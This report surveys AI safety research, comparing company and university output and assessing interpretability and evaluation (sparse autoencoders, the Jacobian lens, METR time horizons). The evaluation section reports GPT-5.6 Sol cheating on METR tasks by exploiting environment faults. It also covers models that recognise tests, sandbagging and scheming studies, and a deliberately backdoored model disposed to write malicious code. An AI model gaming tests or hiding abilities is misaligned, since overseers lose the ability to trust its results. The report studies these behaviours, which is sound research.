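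The team searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. A language model then picked out the papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes alignment as well as bias, privacy and the effects of AI products on users.

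They found 795 such papers from the universities and 383 from the companies. For most of the analysis, they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI and gave it half the citations. On this basis, the results for all research on generative AI were as follows.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
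|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |

OpenAI had only 64 papers, but they averaged 278 citations each. On safety and reliability in particular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to the subject, 16% compared with 12% for the universities.

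This is good evidence that a few companies greatly influence what other researchers read. But it can't reliably show who does most of the work, because the sample leaves out every other university. Adding more of them would increase the academic total without changing the companies'.

The citation totals also depend heavily on a few papers. The team noticed that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had 13,000 citations. That is more than all of Meta's papers in the study received together, so the companies' true lead is larger than reported. But many of the people who cite that paper are building better chatbots, so their citations are weak evidence of its value to safety.

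The number of papers in the study is also slightly uncertain. Strauss and colleagues report 1,178 safety papers "from" 9,439 papers on generative AI, but 9,439 is the sum of the safety papers and the papers in a row labelled "All Generative AI". Safety's share is about 12.5% if that row excludes the safety papers, and about 14.3% if it includes them and the total therefore counts them twice. The difference matters little for the comparison of companies with universities.

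### Who controls the models and data

A university group can write an influential paper about a company's model and still depend on the company for everything the group knows about that model. Strauss and colleagues list information that companies have and outsiders mostly lack, including logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models, and the results of internal tests. Outside researchers must rely on public tests, databases of incidents that reached the press, and a few collections of released conversations.

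But a company may not examine all the data it has. Anthropic built Clio, a system for studying how people use its models while protecting their privacy. Clio covered Anthropic's consumer app but not the traffic from businesses that build their own products on the model. Those products may lack some of the consumer app's safeguards.

The SSRC team proposes graded access, similar to the disclosure of trading data in financial markets. Approved academics would see limited samples of a company's records, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers would get some legal protection, because records that reveal a danger can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

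By late 2026 outside access was growing, but mostly on the companies' terms. METR's six days at OpenAI followed a serious incident. In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI said in its October statement that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and the three researchers it had just fired were urging it to keep that promise. Whether the arrangement amounts to independent scrutiny will depend on what the assessors can see and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

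Public money doesn't remove the dependence on AI companies. The British institute works with Google DeepMind under a research agreement. The government is also putting £100 million into a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cost a company less than their list price and can be very useful to scientists, but a laboratory that relies on them has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them.

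### The dispute over working for a company

The practical reason to work at a company is that some experiments require a frontier model's internals, its training process or a great deal of computing power. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team, far more than any university could offer. The team lasted less than a year, so such resources can also disappear quickly.

Another argument applies even if a safety team has little power. A commenter in the forum discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked* concedes that researchers with good alternatives should avoid a purely ceremonial post at a big company, but doubts that safety research there is ceremonial. Some safety researchers need to know what is happening inside the leading companies, and can use that knowledge later in their careers. Colleagues who make models more powerful may also take the risks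 more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who is worried.

Staff have some bargaining power too. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argued in December 2026 that people inside companies should object loudly to bad decisions, and sometimes resign and speak in public. He thinks this works partly because companies fear losing people they need and finding it harder to recruit. The argument depends on safety researchers being hard to replace and willing to leave, but a valuable job with large amounts of stock gives them a reason to stay.

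One concern, however, is that employers narrow the questions their researchers study. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on eight subjects that matter once people are using a product, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found 67 from the companies (4% of the companies' papers on generative AI) and 217 from the universities (6% of theirs). Only six company papers concerned effects on human behaviour, and no paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The SSRC team attributes the companies' choices to commercial incentives and a philosophy that prioritizes extreme future risks.

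The gap between companies and universities is smaller than this explanation suggests. If 94% of academic papers also missed these subjects, company ownership can't be the main reason for the neglect. The search matched keywords, so it would have counted a paper on emotional dependence only if the paper used a word like "addictive" or "sycophancy". When the team had two language models examine papers on testing and evaluation, only about 15 to 35% dealt substantively with models in use, and the split was roughly the same for companies and universities. The two groups differed more on particular subjects. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and 53 on medicine, whereas the companies published eight and nine.

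Some evidence also suggests that companies hold back results. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of public AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company might be publishing less for competitive reasons. Papers from universities also fell, even though the three big machine-learning conferences accepted a third more papers in 2024 than in 2023, so some of the decline may come from gaps in the database. DeepMind's larger drop is harder to explain this way, but its turn towards building the Gemini models could explain it just as well as secrecy.

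A company can also use good research for bad ends. It can point to its safety team when governments consider stricter rules, and the team's reputation can attract idealistic engineers who then work on making models more powerful. A researcher might do excellent work and still leave the world less safe, if its main effect was to help the company grow. How likely this is depends on whether the company would have grown just as fast without its safety team, and nobody has measured that.

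If OpenAI fired the three researchers in October for pressing it on safety, staff have less freedom to object than Wiblin's argument requires. If the three broke confidentiality rules, the case still shows how much an employer can restrict contact with outside evaluators, and other staff may become more cautious. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi expected the firings to discourage open discussion in either case. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. An academic could have proposed the same commitments, but would have had much less chance of getting OpenAI to adopt them.

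## Judging whether interpretability has consolidated

Since 2022, interpretability has gained shared tools, more paid positions and methods that build on earlier ones. Its researchers still disagree about what they want explanations for, and they have no accepted way to tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one. The field has some of the five marks of a consolidated subfield but lacks the hardest one to achieve. Interpretability should be the part of alignment research most likely to have consolidated, because it accounts for 28% of safety papers at the big conferences and 26% of the agenda outputs listed for 2025.

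### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Researchers tried to study layers in the obvious way, by finding out what makes each artificial neuron respond, and found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

The most popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent Italy, France and Spain. It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

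Italy = (1, 0)
France = (−0.5, 0.87)
Spain = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron has the same value for France and Spain, so it isn't enough on its own to tell them apart. A concept's readout is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in the concept's direction, with negative totals set to zero. For a text about France, this gives 0 for Italy, 1 for France and 0 for Spain. But if a text mentions both Italy and France, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts for Italy and France are only 0.5 each, so the scheme works well only if few concepts are active at once.

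In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover them. It converts a layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

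where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example, a successful autoencoder would find three features, and only one would be active on a text about France. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

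### From features to circuits

A list of features doesn't explain how a model reaches an answer, so researchers look for circuits, sets of components that carry out a computation together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a common method with two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". Researchers run the model on the Italian prompt and save its activations, then run it on the French prompt and replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about the country. The test can't reveal components that handle what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

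An attribution graph uses features to give a similar account of one answer. Each point is a feature, and each arrow shows an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another. In an imaginary graph for "the capital of the country that contains Milan is", a Milan feature would lead to an Italy feature, and the Italy feature and a capital-city feature would both lead to "Rome". If the Italy feature has a strength of 2 and each unit adds 1.5 to the score for "Rome", the arrow between them has a value of 3. Switching off the Italy feature should lower the score by about 3. The actual change often differs from the arrow's value, because many attribution methods extrapolate from the effect of a very small change.

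In 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits this way, along with a long study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *J-Space* (2026), a sceptical article about the company's later work, the study traced hidden multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry and circuits that work in several languages.

### The rise of sparse autoencoders, and the doubts

In 2022 superposition was a fairly new idea, and researchers had only begun to apply sparse autoencoders to it. In 2023 several groups, including one at Anthropic, used them to find features in language models that seemed to have clear meanings. By the end of 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also built sparse autoencoders. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists 17 outputs on the method that year, including Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made autoencoders for Google's open Gemma models.

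*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025) had nearly 30 contributors from companies, universities and non-profits. It describes sparse autoencoders and their close relatives as the most popular way to break a network into parts without specifying in advance what to look for, then lists many problems with them.

One problem is that the autoencoders lose information. Researchers measure the loss by replacing a layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model performs. With a 16-million-feature autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. In GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, performance fell by 10% when the autoencoder was trained on data from the task at hand, and by 40% when it was trained on the full range of text. A larger autoencoder loses less, but in the extreme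 case it would have a separate feature for every piece of data, which would explain nothing.

The features also depend on the data. Autoencoders trained on pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusing a harmful request, whereas ones trained on chats did. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose later reported that autoencoders can learn different features even from the same data, which fits poorly with the method's aim of finding a network's basic units. The method did have successes, such as a single feature that identified acceptable English sentences more accurately than a standard dataset's official labels.

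In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and said their team would give the method lower priority. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a conversation published the same month, Nanda (2025) discussed waning enthusiasm for the method and a shift from seeking perfect understanding to solving practical problems. Nanda leads DeepMind's interpretability work on language models, so the loss of interest extended beyond one researcher.

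Other groups continued this line of work. Arb Research lists 44 outputs on it for 2025, compared with 17 in the previous edition, although the 2025 search was more thorough. Some newer papers, such as *SAEs Are Good for Steering—If You Select the Right Features*, defend the method.

### Do researchers share a question?

By the end of 2025 the practical approach was called pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* defines it as applying lightweight tools to concrete safety problems and measuring progress on simplified versions of those problems, rather than trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. The main tools are probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations, and steering, which changes a model's behavior by changing its activations.

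Suppose researchers want to know when a model is lying. A pragmatist might train a probe on honest and dishonest answers and check whether it catches new lies. Someone with the more ambitious aim would look for the mechanism that produces the lie, since a probe detects a correlation and could miss kinds of deception that were not in its training data. The pragmatist can reply that a probe is available now, while nobody has come close to fully explaining a large model.

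It is hard to tell how many people favour each approach. Arb Research estimates that pragmatic interpretability had 30 to 60 full-time equivalents in 2025, compared with 100 to 200 for reverse engineering. But the entry for "other interpretability" has the same estimate as the pragmatic one and the same ten names, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the estimate was probably left over when someone split one entry into two. Three more entries, on steering, lie detection and monitoring concepts, mostly use the same lightweight tools as pragmatic interpretability and have another 80 to 250 full-time equivalents between them. The number of people doing pragmatic work is therefore probably higher than the estimate in its own entry.

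The dispute over aims is also older than the pragmatic turn. In 2018 the researcher Zachary Lipton called the motivations and methods of interpretability "diverse and occasionally discordant". Seven years later, Sharkey and colleagues quoted him and wrote that the field still needed better answers about which goals to pursue, how to grade success and even how to define interpretability. They attributed the shortage of tools that make real systems safer partly to this "absence of paradigmatic clarity".

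A field can consolidate while mixing scientific and practical aims, as medicine does with its biologists and doctors, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend that interpretability pursue both at once. But a shared question should help researchers decide which experiments are worth doing, and the two camps often disagree about that. Researchers with scientific aims would spend a year on a complete account of a tiny network, which those with practical aims would consider a distraction. Both groups study what a network is computing, but they only partly agree on what they want to find out about it, and this has changed little since 2022.

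### Shared tools

The change in tools is much clearer. In 2022 a newcomer could use probes and replace activations, but would have had to build a sparse autoencoder from scratch. By 2025 a newcomer could download ready-made autoencoders for open models and free software for tracing circuits. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, now also has readouts from a method that Anthropic published in July 2026.

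The field also has common tests. SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders, while MIB covers mechanistic interpretability methods more widely. Other benchmarks cover lie detectors and methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. A group can use these benchmarks to show that its new method beats an old one on the same tasks, provided others accept that the tasks measure the right thing.

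The toolkit still has gaps. Sharkey and colleagues found no agreement on which networks everyone should study in depth, as geneticists study the fruit fly. An ideal network would be inexpensive and open, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starting points. The networks in use met only some of these conditions, and most research had covered just three families of models. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of closed models such as Claude, so they have to repeat a company's experiments on other models.

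Even so, groups that disagree about the value of sparse autoencoders can train the same kind of autoencoder on the same model and compare results. Interpretability now has shared tools, a sign of consolidation that it mostly lacked in 2022.

### Results that build on one another

Interpretability methods increasingly build on earlier ones. Superposition gave researchers a reason to build sparse autoencoders. These led to transcoders, which predict the next layer's activations instead of reconstructing the current ones, and so describe a step of the computation as well as its input. Researchers then used transcoder features in attribution graphs.

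The most prominent result of 2026 belongs to a different line of work. In 2020 a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to activations from a middle layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. It works poorly in early layers because they represent information differently from the last one. The tuned lens, published in 2023, added a trained correction that made the readout more accurate but a less faithful guide to how far the model had got by that layer.

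Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated the correction from the model itself. They measured how a tiny change in each activation at a given layer would affect the activations at the final layer, both at that point in the text and at every later point. The table of these effects for one text is called a Jacobian. They averaged the tables over 1,000 prompts to obtain one table, J, for each layer. Applied to activations h, their Jacobian lens is

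lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm and W are the model's usual final steps, which rescale the activations and turn them into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging is there to separate words the model is generally ready to use from those that happen to matter in one text. Because J includes effects that pass through later layers, the method also addresses a weakness of the logit lens that Sharkey and colleagues had pointed out, at least for small changes.

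When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. They use the term "J-space" for the set of representations that the lens picks out. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations and can hold about 25 concepts at a time. In another test, the model was asked to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and the J-space contained 9 and then 7.

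As in the example of three countries in two neurons, the J-space has more directions than dimensions, and only a few are strongly active at once. The lens takes its list of concepts from the model's vocabulary, so it needs no sparse autoencoder, but in its basic form it misses any concept that takes more than one word or word fragment to express. Its readouts are also mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the model.

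Interpretability's methods have accumulated, but its knowledge of what models contain has done so more slowly and only in part. Features from one autoencoder may not reappear in another, and in 2025 it was still uncertain how far findings carried over between model families. Nanda's independent replication of some of the J-space results on an open model is therefore more encouraging than another result on Claude would have been. The Jacobian lens is too new to count as a lasting change, but the six years of work leading up to it do count.

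### Posts and organisations

Interpretability had some dedicated researchers in 2022, including Chris Olah's group at Anthropic. By 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had named interpretability teams, and Anthropic had a separate group for "model psychiatry". The 2024 agenda review lists two for-profit companies in the area, Goodfire and Leap. Leap sells a service for examining what a model has learned. Among the smaller groups, Timaeus studies how structure forms during training, and Simplex studies what a model must keep track of to predict its data.

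The annual reviews give the following estimates in full-time equivalents.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering in general | 80 | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders | No separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Concepts chosen in advance | No estimate | 10–100 | 50–100 |
| Causal abstractions | No estimate | 1–10 | 10–30 |
| How structure forms in training | 10 | 10+ | 10–50 |
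| Pragmatic interpretability | – | – | 30–60 |

The scope of the entries has changed over time. In 2023, the first row covers only the complete reconstruction of a model's algorithms, but in 2024 it is a catch-all that overlaps with most of the other rows. The third row covers the search for concepts that researchers have picked beforehand, and its 2025 figure covers only work on monitoring those concepts.

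Adding up a column would count many people more than once. The 14 interpretability entries for 2025 add up to between 384 and 934 full-time equivalents, and the upper figure is well above McAleese's estimate for all of technical AI safety. The estimates for sparse autoencoders are rough guesses, but they are the best evidence of growth because the 2024 and 2025 ranges barely overlap and the description of the agenda stayed the same.

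None of this gives a reliable growth rate, but people can clearly make a career of interpretability at a company, a start-up or a non-profit. The field therefore has dedicated jobs, which are one mark of consolidation. It already had some in 2022, when there were far fewer places to work.

### How to tell whether an explanation is right

An explanation of a network can be convincing and wrong. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, people interpreted directions in the language model BERT by reading the texts that activated each one most strongly. Their interpretations differed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from. Other researchers found that even arbitrarily chosen directions can seem meaningful. One critique of sparse autoencoders reports that they can find interpretable features even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If so, a feature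 that makes sense to people isn't necessarily something the model uses.

Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They list several better tests:

- predicting what will happen when one changes a component
- explaining the model's unusual mistakes
- building a replacement part by hand and checking that the network still works
- trying the method on a network whose workings are already known, because somebody wrote them
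- using the explanation to do something useful, preferably better than simpler methods can

Researchers accept all of these as evidence but don't agree on which should decide a dispute. DeepMind's team gave practical results enough weight to change its plans. Someone studying models for scientific reasons could accept the same results and continue, since a feature can be real without being the best tool for any particular task. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that if the goal is safety or fairness, treating interpretability as the problem rules out solutions that don't involve it. In early 2025 Sharkey and colleagues conceded that interpretability methods did not yet outperform methods that don't use a model's internals.

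The J-space study shows how much better the testing can be. In one experiment, researchers replaced the J-space representation of Spanish with that of French while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it was continuing the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. A vague claim that the model "knows" the language would not have predicted both results. Removing the strongest J-space representations left most basic abilities intact but damaged more complicated reasoning.

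Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on models with deliberately planted flaws. For a model disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In ordinary alignment tests, it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", apparently because the model recognised the test, and removing these representations could bring out hidden harmful tendencies. Such interpretations are harder to check when nobody planted the flaw, but the change in behaviour is evidence for them beyond the suggestive words.

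Finally, they tested whether teaching a model what to say when interrupted would also change its behaviour when it wasn't interrupted, as it should if the model's processing uses representations of what it might say. They trained a model to state ethical principles when stopped and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

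The larger claim is that the J-space resembles the brain's global workspace, a hypothetical system that makes selected information available to many mental processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this comparison to introduce the study to the public. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory. In the first draft of their comments, they objected that the study had not shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information seen in the brain, and that 25 concepts was far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind.

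Anthropic's researchers then ran more analyses and found that the J-space soon settled on one interpretation when given ambiguous evidence, and that its many words seemed to express only about six distinct ideas. The neuroscientists thought this pointed to limited capacity, but were still unsure how closely it matched the limit in humans. The exchange went well because both sides knew what evidence would count, but that standard came from decades of brain research. Interpretability has no equivalent standard for deciding whether a feature is real or a circuit is complete.

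Some groups have explained the same network behaviour in different ways. Unlike early researchers of electricity with their one-fluid and two-fluid theories, interpretability researchers have not agreed on when two explanations are equivalent and when one is wrong. They have better tests than they did in 2022, but still no accepted way to settle disputes.

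## Judging whether evaluation has consolidated

Evaluation has more of the five marks of a consolidated subfield than interpretability does. Its researchers mostly agree on which abilities to test, they share tools, and companies, governments and non-profits pay people to do the work. But in 2026 the best-known measure of AI ability stopped giving reliable readings for the newest models, in one case because the model cheated so often. Evaluators also have no agreed way to infer a level of risk from a test result, even though company policies and European law rely on those results.

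### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts from a threat, such as the possibility that an AI system could do AI research by itself, with each model speeding up work on the next. Evaluators can't safely wait to see whether this happens, so they choose tasks the system would have to do along the way, like finding a bug in a training program. The easiest tasks to use are self-contained and have results a computer can check.

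The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A language model only produces text, so evaluators connect it to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. They run the model on a small development set of tasks and look at why it fails. Some failures are spurious, such as when the scaffold cuts off a long file or the model refuses a harmless request. METR's March 2024 procedure required evaluators to keep making repairs until no spurious failures were left (METR, 2024). They also had to deal with every major type of failure, or at least fix the five most common causes and find that new types kept appearing.

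The evaluators then run the model on a separate test set, because repairs tailored to a few tasks could make it look better than it is. If a spurious failure occurs in testing, they can fix it and rerun the task, work around it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. The last option may overstate the model's ability, but that is the safer mistake when judging whether a model is dangerous. An outsider can read the transcripts to check that the evaluators followed the rules.

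Inferring risk from a score is the hardest step. If a model completes a task without cheating, it has the ability to do that task. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a better scaffold might have helped. Neither result shows whether the model would do anything harmful without being asked.

Testing whether a model tends to do something requires nearly the opposite conditions from testing whether it can. A test of ability gives the model every advantage. For example, to find out whether a model can write a misleading report, one can just tell it to. A test of tendency has to avoid pushing the model towards either answer or letting it notice that it is being tested, so one might give it a failed experiment and a manager who is hoping for good news, and see what it writes.

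The annual agenda reviews described capability evaluation in almost the same words in 2023, 2024 and 2025, as making tools to check whether a model has a certain ability or tendency, which is good evidence that researchers share a question. They agree less about what makes a fair test of a tendency. Arb Research notes that critics of deception tests call the scenarios contrived, and that some accuse the researchers of attributing human traits to models.

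### From one team to a profession

When Beth Barnes was building her tests of language models at ARC in 2022, hardly anyone did such work full-time. In a later talk, she described the early set-up, in which a program on a rented server sent text to a model and carried out the commands that came back. The model could run code, write out its reasoning, or start another copy of itself to work on part of the task.

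Her team, ARC Evals, became METR. For 2023, Gavin estimated 13 full-time equivalents at ARC and about 50 elsewhere, with roughly $20 million in funding, excluding the new government efforts. He separately listed evaluations meant to give politicians clear measures and shocking examples, because their purpose was to prepare for regulation. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated over 100 full-time equivalents and listed the funders as "basically everyone". It named METR, the British institute, Epoch AI and Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive or scheme.

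Several people appear in more than one of the 2025 edition's 12 entries, so adding up the staff listed in each would count them more than once. Arb Research lists the following numbers of papers.

| Mainly about ability | Papers | About deception and awareness | Papers | Mixed | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities in general | 34 | Deception | 13 | Red-teaming | 57 |
| Autonomy | 13 | Awareness of itself and its situation | 11 | Other | 20 |
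| Weapons of mass destruction | 6 | Sandbagging | 9 | | |
| Progress towards AGI | 5 | Scheming | 7 | | |
| Self-replication | 3 | Hidden messages | 5 | | |

(The grouping is approximate, since the general capability entry includes some tests of tendency.)

The 20 papers on sandbagging and test awareness bear on whether the other tests can be trusted, because a model that detects it is being tested could hide an ability or behave better than usual.

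The work has also broadened. METR (2025) reported that its risk assessments grew out of testing models, and by then it was also reviewing companies' own assessments, including Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Dedicated posts are the clearest of the five marks, since METR, company teams and the safety institutes are all hiring. The only real doubt is whether these are alignment posts, because the 2024 reviewers considered evaluation a useful input to safety work but arguably not safety work itself.

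### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. For some tasks, METR relies on experts' estimates. It runs the model six times on each task, and people review any run that looks like cheating.

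Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One can write it as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model's chance of success is then 50% on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

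A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

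### Why it became a common yardstick

Most benchmark scores are percentages, and 60% on one test can't be compared with 60% on another. Hours are easier to understand, and models from different years can be plotted on one graph. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A policymaker could understand that trend without knowing anything about the tasks.

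Other organisations soon adopted time horizons. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's figures, and Arb Research's entry on autonomy tests describes their purpose in terms of time horizons. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the idea to what OpenAI's model can do without writing out its reasoning. Its estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, close to the British institute's estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Two groups can now ask the same question in the same units and get similar answers, which is progress that interpretability research lacks.

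Evaluation software is also spreading. In a June progress report, METR (2026) announced that it had released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, as open-source software, and that at least one government unit was using it. Evaluators have shared tools, though these can still produce inaccurate results.

### Why the readings stopped being reliable

A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and estimating it requires many tasks that the model fails. In January METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, increasing the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends on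 a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve.

Errors in the human times make this worse. If a four-hour task is wrongly recorded as taking 20 hours, a model that completes it appears to have done 20 hours' work. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have been overestimated, so the strongest models tend to look better than they are. In March, METR (2026) very tentatively estimated that correcting for overestimated times could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

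In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published three estimates (METR, 2026). The results depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
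|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit rose to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the problem to a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when someone puts on boots.

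METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, basing this on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it.

The cheating also made it harder to distinguish Sol's abilities from its tendencies. A model that games a task may or may not be able to do it properly, so evaluators had to know whether Sol was attempting a task as intended before they could measure its ability. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models game tasks.

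### What the hours mean outside the test

Even within the reliable range, equal proportional increases in time horizon don't reflect equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI systems as 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The two steps look equal on METR's graph, which matters for anyone extrapolating the trend.

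Time horizons vary even more with the kind of work. METR (2026) notes in its list of limitations that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and using a computer screen than for software tasks. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The test tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Their instructions are clear, and the people whose times serve as the human baseline are new to the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives figures for the company's real research. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

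Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes figures like these as proof that METR's graph badly overstates what AI can do on real research, and argues that the gap is growing. He is right that a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean 16 hours of a researcher's ordinary work, but METR had already warned about this. OpenAI's figures are the company's own estimates for a different mix of tasks, and they also show success rising quickly. The two sets of numbers are compatible if real work is much harder for agents than tidy work of the same length.

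METR has moved towards messier tasks in its latest tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the additions as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of these asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results. Such tasks are closer to real research, but people have to judge the answers, and judges may disagree.

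Evaluation methods do build on one another, as Fithian's reanalysis and METR's successive sets of tasks show, but the measurements soon go out of date. For example, GPT-6 Astra nearly exhausted the tasks for reasoning without written steps, whose creators had predicted that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. Researchers can use the accumulated results to see trends and catch bad forecasts, but the results don't yet explain much.

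### Faulty benchmarks and models that notice tests

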